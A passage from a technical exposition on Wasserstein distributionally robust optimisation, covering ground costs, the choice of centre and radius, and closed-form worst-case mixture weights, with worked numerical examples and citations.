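At a common coverage of 90%, $\ell_1$ is by far the harshest cost on a single option, although it looked the most lenient at a common radius of 4. An $\ell_1$ ball large enough to contain many moderate errors also contains one enormous error, which the adversary will choose.

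For the same reason, an $\ell_1$ radius has to grow with the number of options. If each estimate has a typical error of 1, the total error over 100 options is about 100. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply the radius by $G/n$ when they replace the full set of $n$ responses with a sample of $G$. The conversion between norms also depends on the criterion, since for regret they prove that $\ell_\infty$ acts like $\ell_1$ with twice the radius.

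### Estimates that are not equally reliable

So far every estimate has been equally trustworthy. A matrix inside the norm removes that restriction. Bertsimas, Pachamanova and Sim (2004), in *Robust Linear Optimization Under General Norms*, characterised robust linear programs for an arbitrary norm, and *Robust Optimization Approaches for Portfolio Selection* (2020) states their theorem for errors with $\|Mh\| \le \delta$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix. Substituting $y = Mh$ turns the constraint into $\|y\| \le \delta$ and the change in value $\langle \pi, h\rangle$ into $\langle (M^\top)^{-1}\pi, y\rangle$. The penalty is therefore

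$$\delta\,\big\|(M^\top)^{-1}\pi\big\|_*.$$

Take the $\ell_1$ norm and let $M$ be diagonal with positive entries $a_1, \dots, a_n$. The ground cost is then $\sum_i a_i |h_i|$ and the penalty is

$$\delta \max_i \frac{\pi_i}{a_i}.$$

A large $a_i$ raises the ground cost of errors in option $i$, so it represents more trust in that estimate. Suppose the first option's estimate comes from a small pilot study and deserves half as much trust as the others, with $a = (0.5, 1, 1, 1)$. At radius 4, the first value may be off by 8 and each of the others by 4. Putting all the weight on the first option now guarantees only 2. Splitting it evenly between the first and second options guarantees 5, and putting one third on the first and two thirds on the second guarantees 6.

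It is easy to invert these weights by mistake. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive the corresponding result for regression, where a quadratic cost with weights $\Lambda_{ii}$ leads to the penalty term $\sqrt{\sum_i \beta_i^2/\Lambda_{ii}}$ on the coefficients $\beta$, so a smaller weight means a heavier penalty. Using the variance of each estimate as its weight, instead of the inverse, favours the options with the worst data.

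Wang and colleagues use the weighted $\ell_1$ cost with weights $\mu_i$ that describe how well the training data cover each response. The penalty becomes $\delta\max_i \pi_i/\mu_i$, which is large when a policy favours responses that the data hardly cover. Because the $\mu_i$ sum to one, the radius now limits the average error rather than the total. The $\pi_i$ also sum to one, so some $\pi_i$ must exceed its $\mu_i$ unless $\pi = \mu$. Therefore $\max_i \pi_i/\mu_i$ is at least 1, with equality only if $\pi = \mu$, and the penalty pulls the mixture towards the distribution of the data. With equal weights $\mu_i = 1/4$ and radius 1, this is the ordinary $\ell_1$ cost with radius 4.

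### Errors that move together

If the same assessor scored two options, both scores may be too high for the same reason. A covariance matrix $A$ of the estimation errors can represent this. With the ground cost $\sqrt{h^\top A^{-1} h}$, known as the Mahalanobis distance, the penalty is

$$\delta\sqrt{\pi^\top A\,\pi}.$$

Blanchet and colleagues prove the required result that the dual of $\sqrt{x^\top \Lambda x}$ is $\sqrt{x^\top \Lambda^{-1} x}$ for any positive definite $\Lambda$. (Their printed proof has $\Lambda$ in places where $\Lambda^{1/2}$ belongs, but the lemma is correct.) The quantity $\sqrt{\pi^\top A\pi}$ is the standard deviation of the error in the mixture's value, so the radius is now a number of standard deviations and has no unit.

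Let each error have standard deviation 2, and let only the first two be correlated. At radius 2, all the weight on the first option guarantees $10 - 2\cdot 2 = 6$, whatever the correlation. The even split between the first two options does depend on it:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the even split | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 6.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 5.54 |
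| 0.9 | 1.95 | 5.10 |

The split has the better guarantee only when the correlation is below 0.125. Above that, the two options' errors are too similar for splitting to justify giving up a point of estimated value.

A covariance matrix is often hard to obtain from only a handful of estimates. A rougher approach is to group the options by source of information and define the ground cost as the sum of the largest errors in each group. Kuhn and colleagues list the dual of a sum of norms over separate blocks as the maximum of the blocks' dual norms, so the rule gives a penalty of $\delta$ times the largest total weight on any one group. Suppose one assessor scored the first two options and another scored the last two. At radius 6, putting all the weight on the first option guarantees 4, splitting it evenly between the first assessor's options guarantees only 3, and putting half on the first and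 half on the third guarantees 4.5. Grouping also limits the apparent benefit of listing near-copies of one option, a problem that becomes severe at large radii.

Dependence between parameters also affects probability guarantees. *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (2025) points out that the classical guarantees for ellipsoidal and budget sets assume independent parameters, whereas Bertsimas and colleagues give guarantees that allow arbitrary dependence. A radius from a formula for independent errors may give less protection than stated when applied to one assessor's scores, because their errors may be correlated.

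### Errors in the parameters behind the values

Often nobody estimates the options one by one. A model computes all the values from a few parameters, $r = \Phi\theta$, where each row of the matrix $\Phi$ lists an option's features and $\theta$ holds the value of one unit of each feature. It then makes sense to put the ground cost on errors in $\theta$. The penalty follows from a one-line derivation made for this case: since $\langle \pi, \Phi\theta\rangle = \langle \Phi^\top\pi, \theta\rangle$, the worst-case value is

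$$\langle \pi, \Phi\hat\theta\rangle - \delta\,\|\Phi^\top\pi\|_*.$$

The vector $\Phi^\top\pi$ gives the mixture's exposure to each parameter. In the running example, let $\hat\theta = (2, 1)$ and give the options the features $(4,2)$, $(3,2)$, $(1,3)$ and $(0,1)$, which reproduce the values 10, 8, 5 and 1. With an $\ell_1$ cost on the parameters and radius 1, putting all the weight on the first option guarantees a value of $10 - 4 = 6$. Splitting the weight evenly between the first two options guarantees only $9 - 3.5 = 5.5$, because both depend mainly on the first parameter and an error in it moves both values in the same direction.

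The $\ell_\infty$ cost is no longer neutral either, because exposures need not sum to one. They sum to 6 for the first option and to 1 for the fourth. At radius 2, the first option's worst case is −2 and the fourth's is −1, so the fourth now ranks above the first.

*Worst-Case Contagion in Financial Networks* (2026) uses a penalty of this form, in which a matrix translates movements in asset prices into losses for the institutions in a network. An $\ell_1$ limit represents a shock to a single asset, and the worst case is the largest optimal value among $2m$ linear programs for $m$ assets. An $\ell_\infty$ limit represents joint movements and requires $2^m$ programs, one for each combination of rises and falls. With 20 assets, the $\ell_1$ limit requires 40 programs and the $\ell_\infty$ limit more than a million. If no institution holds a short position, the signs of the exposures are known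 in advance, so only one joint movement needs to be checked.

An $\ell_2$ cost on the parameters is the same as a covariance-scaled cost with $A = \Phi\Phi^\top$, since $\|\Phi^\top\pi\|_2 = \sqrt{\pi^\top\Phi\Phi^\top\pi}$. When there are fewer parameters than options, this $A$ has no inverse, so the corresponding cost on objective vectors is infinite for any error that no change in $\theta$ could produce.

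### Values the adversary may not change

*Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) allows a transport cost to take any value from zero to infinity, including infinity itself, as long as it is lower semicontinuous. In classification, Blanchet and colleagues assign an infinite cost to changing a data point's label, so the adversary can move its predictors but not its label. The cost also doesn't have to be a distance in the strict sense, and *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses several that are not.

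For a list of options, an infinite $a_i$ means that the decision-maker knows option $i$'s value exactly, so the term $\pi_i/a_i$ drops out of the penalty. Suppose a signed contract fixes the second option's value at 8. At radius 4 with the $\ell_1$ cost, putting weight $w$ on the first option and the rest on the second guarantees $8 + 2w - 4w = 8 - 2w$, so any weight on the first option lowers the guarantee. Below radius 2, all the weight should go to the first option. Splitting the weight is optimal only at radius 2, where every split gives the same guarantee, because the adversary can change only the first option's value however the weight is split. The $\ell_\infty$ cost gives the same formula here, so a single exact value is enough to make the $\ell_\infty$ penalty affect the choice.

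The ground cost can also depend on the direction of the error. Someone who worries about overestimates could assign a higher cost to errors that raise a value, or forbid them. This doesn't change the worst-case value under an $\ell_p$ cost, because the worst error never needs to raise a value. It can matter when errors are negatively correlated and the worst error lowers one option's value while raising another's. It also matters for regret.

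### Estimating the cost from data

Blanchet and colleagues propose learning the cost matrix from data instead of choosing it by hand. They use a metric-learning method that keeps similar data points with the same label close together and pushes points with different labels apart. They then choose the radius by cross-validation. On all six data sets, which had small training samples, the learned linear cost gave a lower average test loss than $\ell_1$-regularised logistic regression (0.126 against 0.428 on one data set). Its accuracy was higher on four and slightly lower on the other two.

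These results are encouraging but don't isolate the benefit of learning. The comparison method corresponds to an $\ell_\infty$ cost and the learned cost is a stretched $\ell_2$ cost, so some of the gain could come from the change of norm. The experiments don't include a plain $\ell_2$ penalty, which would separate the two effects. The uncertain quantities are also the predictors of a classifier, for which every data point is informative. Learning a cost for objective vectors would instead require a record of past estimates paired with the true values found later. The sample covariance of the errors in that record is an obvious first candidate for $A$.

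### Changes of unit and common shifts

The radius has the same unit as the values, unless the cost divides the unit out. Converting the running example from euros to cents changes the estimates to $(1000, 800, 500, 100)$, so the radius has to change from 4 to 400. If it stays at 4, the first option guarantees 996 and the even split with the second guarantees only 898, so there is no longer a reason to hedge. Multiplying the ground cost by a constant $\alpha > 1$ weakens the penalty in the same way. Kuhn and colleagues list the dual of $\alpha\|\cdot\|_p$ as $\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\|\cdot\|_{p^*}$, so the radius has to grow by the factor $\alpha$ to compensate. A mismatch between radius and scale is easy to overlook when the values are scores from a learned model, because the scores' scale may have no outside meaning and may change whenever someone retrains or normalises the model.

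Measuring errors as percentages avoids the problem of units but requires a meaningful zero. The cost $\sum_i |h_i|/\hat r_i$ gives the penalty $\delta\max_i \pi_i\hat r_i$. With a radius of 0.4, the first value can fall by 40%, from 10 to 6. After adding 100 to every value, the same radius lets the first value fall from 110 to 66.

If the ground cost doesn't depend on the estimates, adding a constant to every estimate doesn't affect the choice, because every mixture's worst-case value rises by that constant. If the adversary shifts every option's value by $c$, the ranking of the options is also unchanged, but the shift costs $n|c|$ under $\ell_1$, $\sqrt n\,|c|$ under $\ell_2$ and $|c|$ under $\ell_\infty$. Under $\ell_\infty$ the adversary can use its whole budget on this shift, which is why the $\ell_\infty$ cost never changes the choice.

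Under $\ell_2$ with radius 4, the worst error for equal weights is $(-2,-2,-2,-2)$, a common shift of −2. When all the weight is on the first option, the worst error is $(-4,0,0,0)$, which is a common shift of −1 plus the zero-sum error $(-3,1,1,1)$. The rule therefore compares the two mixtures at different average values, which makes spreading the weight look worse than it would if the average were fixed.

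Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the level is uncertain. The level matters to someone who could decline all the options in favour of something whose value is certain. Preference data provide no information about the level. Wang and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry model, which many developers use to learn rewards from human comparisons. In this model, the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes none of the model's predictions.

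One remedy is to fix the level by setting an infinite cost on errors that don't sum to zero. The resulting penalty is again derived for this case. Let $u$ be the mixture with equal weights. For a zero-sum error, $\langle \pi, h\rangle = \langle \pi - u, h\rangle$, and $\pi - u$ itself sums to zero, so the adversary can align the error with it. With the $\ell_2$ cost, the penalty becomes $\delta\|\pi - u\|_2$. At radius 4:

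| Mixture | $\ell_2$ cost, any error | $\ell_2$ cost, zero-sum errors only |
|---|---|---|
| All on the first option | 6 | 6.54 |
| Half on each of the first two | 6.17 | 7 |
| Equal weights on all four | 4 | 6 |

The lead of the even split over the single option grows from 0.17 to 0.46, and equal weights come much closer to both. Giving common shifts zero ground cost, instead of forbidding them, would not work for worst-case value, because the adversary could lower the value of every option without limit and every mixture would have a worst case of $-\infty$. Only a criterion that compares options with one another, such as regret, would still work.

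### From a belief about errors to a cost

Each penalty in the table must be multiplied by the radius. For the capped budget, the radius is 1 because the cost already contains the limits.

| Belief about the errors | Ground cost of an error $h$ | Penalty on $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| The total error is limited, and it may all fall on one option | $\lVert h\rVert_1$ | $\max_i \pi_i$ |
| The length of the error is limited, and no direction is special | $\lVert h\rVert_2$ | $\lVert \pi\rVert_2$ |
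| Every value may be wrong by the full radius at once | $\lVert h\rVert_\infty$ | 1, so the choice never changes |
| No value is off by more than $b$, and the total is at most $\Gamma b$ | $\max\big(\lVert h\rVert_\infty/b,\ \lVert h\rVert_1/(\Gamma b)\big)$ | $b$ times the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest weights |
| Some estimates are more reliable than others | $\sum_i a_i\lvert h_i\rvert$ | $\max_i \pi_i/a_i$ |
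| The errors have covariance matrix $A$ | $\sqrt{h^\top A^{-1}h}$ | $\sqrt{\pi^\top A\pi}$ |
| Options from the same source are wrong together | Sum over groups of the largest $\lvert h_i\rvert$ | Largest total weight on one group |
| The values come from uncertain parameters, $r = \Phi\theta$ | $\lVert \theta - \hat\theta\rVert$ | $\lVert \Phi^\top\pi\rVert_*$ |
| Option $k$'s value is certain, and the total error elsewhere is limited | $\lVert h\rVert_1$, infinite if $h_k \ne 0$ | $\max_{i \ne k}\pi_i$ |
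| The differences between values are uncertain, but their average is not | $\lVert h\rVert_2$, infinite if $\sum_i h_i \ne 0$ | $\lVert \pi - u\rVert_2$ |

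## Choosing the centre and the radius

The ground cost determines the shape of a Wasserstein ball, and the centre and radius determine its position and size. For a linear objective, two centres with the same average $\hat r$ give the same guarantees at the same radius, but they may need very different radii because they leave different things unknown.

### Four possible centres

If the decision-maker has observed $N$ objective vectors, such as the returns on a list of assets in $N$ past years, but doesn't know the distribution behind them, the empirical distribution of those vectors is a suitable centre. Its mean is the sample mean. Using it assumes that the next vector comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

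A Bayesian posterior combines the data with a prior belief. Suppose the prior mean of every option in the running example is 6, and the prior is as uncertain as the estimates. The posterior mean then lies halfway between the prior mean and the estimates, at $(8, 7, 5.5, 3.5)$. The first option's lead over the second falls from 2 to 1, so under the $\ell_1$ cost the even split between them overtakes the first option at radius 1 instead of 2.

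This posterior already allows for errors in the estimates, so a radius that also covers them is too cautious. The prior or the statistical model may still be wrong, however. In *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets*, Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024) argue that some protection is still needed, because posterior beliefs can lead to poor decisions when the model is uncertain or the observations are few and noisy. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) describes two ways to build a set around a posterior. One limits the divergence from the posterior predictive distribution, which averages over all the models the posterior allows. The other limits the average divergence from the individual models. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of a Wasserstein distance.

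The centre can also describe a population, with each objective vector holding one person's values. Two assessors who disagree about a fact cannot both be right, but people can want different things without anyone being wrong. A complete and accurate survey would therefore justify a radius of zero however much people disagree. Without one, the uncertainty is about the make-up of the population. The earlier distribution gives probability one half each to $(10, 8, 5, 1)$ and $(8, 10, 5, 1)$. If 60% of people, not 50%, hold the first set of values, a tenth of the probability has to move an $\ell_1$ distance of 4, so a radius of 0.4 covers the error.

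A point mass on one learned estimate contains no information about the estimate's errors, so the radius has to account for all of them. A ball around a point mass is also a poor way to include a whole distribution. In the example above, a point mass at the average of the two vectors, $(9, 9, 5, 1)$, is at distance 2 from the distribution because each vector is 2 away from the average. A better estimate of the average can't bring this distance below 2. The distance doesn't matter for a linear objective, because a point mass at the average already gives the correct value for every mixture at radius zero.

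### Why the guarantee works for any centre

Let $\hat\pi$ be the value-robust choice and $\hat V$ its worst-case value over the ball. If the true distribution $P$ lies in the ball, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\langle \hat\pi, r\rangle] \;\ge\; \hat V,$$

because $\hat V$ is the lowest value that any distribution in the ball produces. A ball that contains $P$ with probability at least $1-\beta$ therefore gives a guarantee that holds with probability at least $1-\beta$. It doesn't matter that the decision-maker used the same data to choose $\hat\pi$, since the bound holds for every mixture at once. The guarantee therefore escapes the optimizer's curse.

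Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, points out that this argument does not depend on how the centre was obtained. A forecasting model can supply it, as long as the radius covers the model's error. If a solver needs a finite list of scenarios instead of the full forecast, the error from that approximation adds to the radius.

A learned centre that is usually closer to the truth than the empirical distribution can use the same radius, with a slightly weaker confidence guarantee. Guo proves that if the learned centre is closer for 95% of data sets, a radius that gives the empirical ball 95% confidence gives the learned ball at least 90%.

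### Covering the whole distribution

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn take their radius from a concentration bound, a limit on how often a sample strays far from the distribution that produced it. They assume that the $N$ observations are independent draws from $P$ and that $P$ has light tails, meaning that $\mathbb{E}_P[\exp(\|r\|^a)]$ is finite for some $a > 1$. Normal distributions and all bounded distributions meet this condition. For $n > 2$ options, order 1 and a large enough sample, the empirical ball contains $P$ with probability at least $1-\beta$ if its radius is

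$$\delta_N(\beta) = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2 N}\right)^{1/n}.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the tails and on $n$. Raising the confidence level takes little extra data, because $\beta$ appears only inside a logarithm. But halving the radius takes $2^n$ times as much data, which is 16 times for four options and 1,024 times for ten.

Kuhn and colleagues note that this rate is essentially the best possible for covering the whole distribution. This is because, if $P$ is spread smoothly over an $n$-dimensional region, most of its probability has to move to reach one of the $N$ observed points, and the gaps between those points shrink only like $N^{-1/n}$.

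Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the formula to prove that the guaranteed value converges to the value of the best decision under $P$ if the radius and $\beta$ both shrink at suitable rates as data accumulate. But they advise against using the formula in practice. Its constants are loose, so the ball contains $P$ far more often than the stated confidence requires. The guarantee can also hold when $P$ is outside the ball, and the formula does not depend on what the data look like.

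### Covering only the mean

For a linear objective, where only averages matter, the guarantee holds for every mixture as soon as the true mean is within $\delta$ of $\hat r$:

$$\|\mathbb{E}_P[r] - \hat r\| \le \delta.$$

When $\hat r$ is a sample mean and the values have finite variance, the left-hand side shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$ for any fixed number of options, so halving the radius takes four times as much data.

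To compare the two requirements, suppose each option's value varies independently and uniformly over a range of width 10, and use the $\ell_1$ cost. The points within distance $t$ of at least one of $N$ given points fill a volume of at most $N(2t)^n/n!$. It follows that every distribution on $N$ points is at least

$$\frac{5n}{n+1}\left(\frac{n!}{N}\right)^{1/n}$$

away from $P$. An empirical ball with a smaller radius can't contain $P$, whatever the sample. The table sets this minimum beside the radius that contains the true mean with probability 90%, using a normal approximation. The figures are calculated for this example.

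| Observations | Whole distribution, 4 options | Mean only, 4 options | Whole distribution, 10 options | Mean only, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | at least 2.80 | 1.39 | at least 13.0 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | at least 1.57 | 0.44 | at least 10.3 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | at least 0.89 | 0.14 | at least 8.2 | 0.30 |

The difference can change the decision. Suppose 100 observations average $(10, 8, 5, 1)$. At radius 1.39, the first option guarantees 8.61 and an even split between the first and second options guarantees 8.31, so there is no reason to hedge. At radius 2.80, the guarantees are 7.20 and 7.60, so the split looks better. A decision-maker who insists on covering the whole distribution hedges here against features of $P$ that don't affect expected value.

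Kuhn and colleagues give a bound of this kind that doesn't rely on a normal approximation. Under a stricter tail condition, a radius of $\log(c/\beta)/\sqrt N$ covers the mean and the covariance matrix, measured together in a Euclidean distance. The constant $c$ depends on $n$, so having more options can increase the radius even though the rate is the same.

The faster rate extends beyond linear objectives. Gao (2020) proves in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that, under suitable conditions, a radius of order $N^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for a broad class of losses. The guarantee holds for all decisions simultaneously, apart from a remainder of order $1/N$.

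### Profile inference

In *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) choose the smallest radius for which, with probability $1-\alpha$, the ball contains some distribution, not necessarily $P$, under which the truly best decision is optimal.

Write the condition for a decision or parameter $\theta$ to be optimal as $\mathbb{E}_P[h(r, \theta)] = 0$. The profile function gives the shortest distance from the empirical distribution $P_N$ to any distribution that satisfies the condition:

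$$R_N(\theta) = \inf\{W_q(P, P_N) : \mathbb{E}_P[h(r, \theta)] = 0\}.$$

The radius is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of $R_N(\theta_*)$, where $\theta_*$ is the true value. Since $\theta_*$ is unknown, Blanchet and colleagues derive the limiting distribution of $R_N(\theta_*)$ as the sample grows, and estimate or bound its quantile from the data. The radius again shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$ when the dimension is fixed. Gao notes that this is a large-sample result and gives no guarantee for any particular finite $N$.

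When $\theta$ is a mean, the condition is $\mathbb{E}_P[r] = \theta$. Blanchet and colleagues show that, for a single uncertain quantity, the profile function is then the distance between $\theta$ and the sample mean. The earlier result about averages extends this to a vector of values and any norm. Profile inference for the mean therefore gives the same radius as covering the mean alone.

The method gives a weaker requirement when applied to the choice of option instead of the mean. In the running example, suppose the second option is truly the best. Under the $\ell_1$ cost, the smallest ball containing a distribution that makes it optimal has radius 2, which is enough to close the gap between 10 and 8. If the first option is truly the best, a radius of zero is enough, but the resulting guarantee of 10 may be far too high. So a radius that makes the right choice plausible may not give a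 reliable guarantee of its value.

Radius 2 is also the smallest radius at which the even split does as well as the first option. Blanchet and colleagues prove for linear and logistic regression that the robust solution is optimal for some distribution in the ball, and the same is true of mixtures with a linear objective. An even split can be optimal for a known distribution only if the two options have equal expected values. No distribution closer than 2 to the centre makes them equal, so the even split cannot be the robust solution at a smaller radius.

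In regression experiments on simulated and real data, Blanchet and colleagues found that their radius performed about as well as one chosen by cross-validation, without repeated fitting. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (2025) applies profile inference to an investor who learns about asset returns over time. In simulation, performance stayed fairly stable for moderate radii around the calibrated one and worsened when the radius was too large. This is the paper's evidence for good decisions, because its theory guarantees coverage of a parameter but does not directly guarantee anything about the investor's utility.

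### Testing radii on held-out data

A decision-maker with enough observations can try several radii and see which works best. In the holdout method, they compute a robust choice for each candidate radius from one part of the data and score it on the rest. In $k$-fold cross-validation, they split the data into $k$ parts and use each part once as the test set. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn average the $k$ selected radii, then solve the problem again on all the data using that average.

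They tested these methods on a simulated market of ten assets. Each asset's return is the sum of a common factor and an asset-specific factor, with all factors independent and normal. The $i$-th asset has a mean return of $3i\%$, so means run from 3% to 30%, and assets with higher means are riskier. The investor minimises the expected loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses. The ground cost is $\ell_1$. They drew 200 separate training sets for each of several sample sizes, and could compute each portfolio's true performance because they knew the true distribution.

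With 30, 300 and 3,000 observations, performance on new data improved as the radius rose from zero to a critical value, then got worse. The weights became more equal as the radius grew, which a later section explains. Reliability, the share of training sets for which the guarantee held, never fell as the radius grew, and rose sharply towards 100% near the critical radius. The authors saw this pattern in all their simulations but couldn't prove it.

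With 80% of the data used for training and 20% for testing, the Wasserstein portfolios tended to outperform both the portfolio optimised directly on the sample and one from another robust method. Five-fold cross-validation improved performance slightly and reliability considerably, but took five times as much computation.

Choosing the radius for performance can still leave a guarantee that fails too often. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore also tried choosing it for reliability:

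1. Draw 50 new samples of size $N$ from the data, with replacement. Each leaves out roughly a third of the observations.
2. For each sample and each candidate radius, compute the robust portfolio and its guarantee, and estimate its performance on the observations left out.
3. Take the smallest radius whose guarantee holds in the required share of the 50 samples.

When the target reliability was 90% or 75%, the actual reliability was noticeably higher. The paper suggests that the overlap between the samples may have biased the radius.

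In all these variants the selected radii shrank roughly as $N^{-1/2}$. The concentration bound for ten assets implies $N^{-1/10}$, so the experiment is good evidence that the bound is too pessimistic for choosing portfolios. It is weaker evidence that hedging raises expected value, because the investor in the experiment strongly dislikes bad outcomes, and spreading money over several assets helps avoid them even when the distribution is known.

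For someone who cares only about expected value, hedging has less of an advantage on a test set because, as with a known distribution, some single option always has the highest score. Suppose the training data give average values of $(10, 8, 5, 1)$, so that radius zero selects the first option. If the test averages are $(7, 8, 5, 1)$, an even split between the first two options scores 7.5 and the first option scores 7, so a larger radius does better. If the test averages are $(9, 8, 5, 1)$, the first option scores 9 and radius zero does better. When all the estimates are equally reliable, radius zero will usually do better more often, so a decision-maker who wants a dependable guarantee should choose the radius for reliability rather than by test score.

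For each sample size, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) records the radius that cross-validation selects, the radius with the lowest test loss, and the smallest radius whose guarantee holds in at least 95% of trials.

### Calibrating the radius of a learned or Bayesian centre

With a Bayesian centre, the posterior can determine the radius. *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (2025) describes uncertainty about the weights of a mixture of distributions and uses the smallest radius for which the set has a required posterior probability. The earlier 90% radii for normal errors would be of this kind if those errors described a posterior. The coverage of a radius chosen this way is only as reliable as the prior and the model.

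A record of past estimates can be used to set the radius in a way that depends less on a model. Suppose someone has 19 past cases in which they estimated an objective vector and later learned the true one. They compute the error $\|r - \hat r\|$ in each case and use the 18th smallest as the radius. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The new error is therefore no larger than the radius with probability at least 18/20, or 90%. This method is called split conformal prediction. It requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but the estimator must not have been trained on the past cases.

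Guo uses conformal calibration to set a radius that varies with features of the case, such as sample size or market volatility. For each kind of case, the smallest valid radius would be the quantile of its errors at the target coverage level, which nobody knows exactly. Conformal calibration guarantees coverage only on average over cases. If a tenth of cases are unusually hard, a 90% radius could fail in all of them. In experiments on stock-keeping, simulated portfolios and real financial data, learned and calibrated sets could improve reliability, but they didn't automatically give smaller radii or better decisions.

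*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns about taking a radius from an ordinary conformal interval. Such an interval controls one quantile of an outcome and doesn't ensure that the whole distribution lies in the corresponding ball. The paper recommends using the interval as a reference for the scale of the radius or as a starting value. This limitation matters less for a linear objective if the calibration measures the error in the entire vector of values.

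### Errors that more data do not remove

Concentration bounds, profile inference and cross-validation account for sampling error, the difference between a finite sample and the distribution it came from. They don't account for systematic error, the difference between that distribution and the one the decision-maker cares about. Systematic error arises when, for example, an assessor overrates every option of a certain type or a survey's questions are about the wrong thing.

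Suppose every measurement of the first option is 3 too high, so that the true means are $(7, 8, 5, 1)$ but the sample average settles at $(10, 8, 5, 1)$. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, 10,000 observations of the four options give a radius of 0.14 for the mean. The rule then puts all the weight on the first option and guarantees 9.86, but the option is worth 7. More data shrinks the radius and raises the guarantee towards 10. Cross-validation can't reveal the problem, because the held-out measurements are also 3 too high.

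Kuhn and colleagues describe a model from robust statistics, Peter Huber's contamination model, in which the data come from a mixture of the true distribution and an arbitrary one. If 5% of the recorded values for an option are 60 too high, its average is 3 too high at every sample size. An order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 3 around the recorded distribution contains the true one, because correcting the error means moving 5% of the probability a distance of 60.

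By the triangle inequality, a radius that covers both kinds of error is the sum of a sampling part and a limit $b$ on the systematic part:

$$\delta = \delta_{\text{sampling}} + b.$$

With $b = 3$ and 10,000 observations, the radius is 3.14. The first option guarantees 6.86, below its true value of 7, and an even split between the first and second options guarantees 7.43, below its true value of 7.5. As the sample grows, the radius approaches 3 instead of zero.

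The limit $b$ has to come from outside the sample. Past estimates paired with true values can supply it, so the conformal method covers systematic errors that the old and new cases share. This works for sales forecasts, because actual sales are eventually known. It is much harder for a proxy reward, because the only check on what people value may be another survey with the same faults. The error may also grow during training.

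When no such record exists, the decision-maker can work backwards from the choice. In the running example, the even split overtakes the first option at a radius of 2, so the decision-maker needs to judge only whether the total error in the four average values could plausibly exceed 2. This may be easier than estimating the error exactly.

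## Finding the mixture with the best worst case

With the centre, ground cost and radius settled, the value-robust choice is the mixture that solves

$$\max_{\pi\in\Delta_n}\ \langle \pi,\hat r\rangle - \delta\,\|\pi\|_{p^*}.$$

This problem is convex, so general-purpose software can solve it. For $\ell_p$ costs there is also an exact solution that takes little more work than sorting the estimates. It is easiest to find by starting with the adversary.

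### Lowering the top values to a common level

Kuhn and colleagues treat the worst-case problem as a zero-sum game between the decision-maker and an adversary. Suppose the adversary moves first and picks an error $h$ with $\|h\|_p \le \delta$. The decision-maker then sees the resulting values and takes the best option, worth $\max_i(\hat r_i + h_i)$, so the adversary chooses $h$ to minimize this maximum.

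To bring every value down to a level $t$ or below, the adversary has to take $\hat r_i - t$ off each option above $t$, and it can leave the others alone. This has a cost of $\|(\hat r - t)_+\|_p$, where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. A lower level costs more, so the adversary stops at the $t$ that uses the whole radius:

$$\big\|(\hat r - t)_+\big\|_p = \delta.$$

In the running example with the $\ell_1$ cost and radius 4, the equation is $(10-t)+(8-t)=4$, so $t = 7$. The third option is worth 5, which is already below this level, so the adversary does not lower it.

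In the actual problem the decision-maker moves first. Moving first can't be better than moving second, so no mixture guarantees more than $t$. Some mixture guarantees exactly $t$. This follows from the minimax theorem, by which the order of moves doesn't change the value, because the value is linear in each player's choice and both choose from closed, bounded convex sets. It also follows directly from the weights.

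### The weights

Take $1 < p < \infty$ first. The worst error for a mixture $\pi$ lowers option $i$ by $\delta(\pi_i/\|\pi\|_{p^*})^{p^*-1}$, as shown earlier. The right mixture is the one for which this equals $(\hat r_i - t)_+$. Since $1/(p^*-1) = p-1$, solving for $\pi_i$ gives

$$\pi_i = \frac{(\hat r_i - t)_+^{\,p-1}}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_j (\hat r_j - t)_+^{\,p-1}.$$

Because $\sum_i (\hat r_i - t)_+^{\,p} = \delta^p$, this mixture has estimated value $t + \delta^p/S$ and penalty $\delta \cdot \delta^{p-1}/S = \delta^p/S$. Its guarantee is the difference, $t$, which no mixture can exceed.

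Anava and Levy (2017) solved the $\ell_2$ case in *k\*-Nearest Neighbors*, where they predict the value at a new point by a weighted average of the noisy values at known points. The noise adds a penalty on the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights, and a known point's distance from the new point counts against it, much as a low estimated value counts against an option. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023) extended the solution to general $p$ in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The same rule also appears in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022).

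For $\ell_2$ the exponent $p-1$ is 1, so each option's weight is proportional to its excess over $t$. For $\ell_1$ the exponent is zero, and every option above $t$ gets the same weight. If $k$ options are above the level, then

$$t = \frac{\hat r_1 + \dots + \hat r_k - \delta}{k},$$

with the options sorted from best to worst. The right $k$ is the one that maximises this expression.

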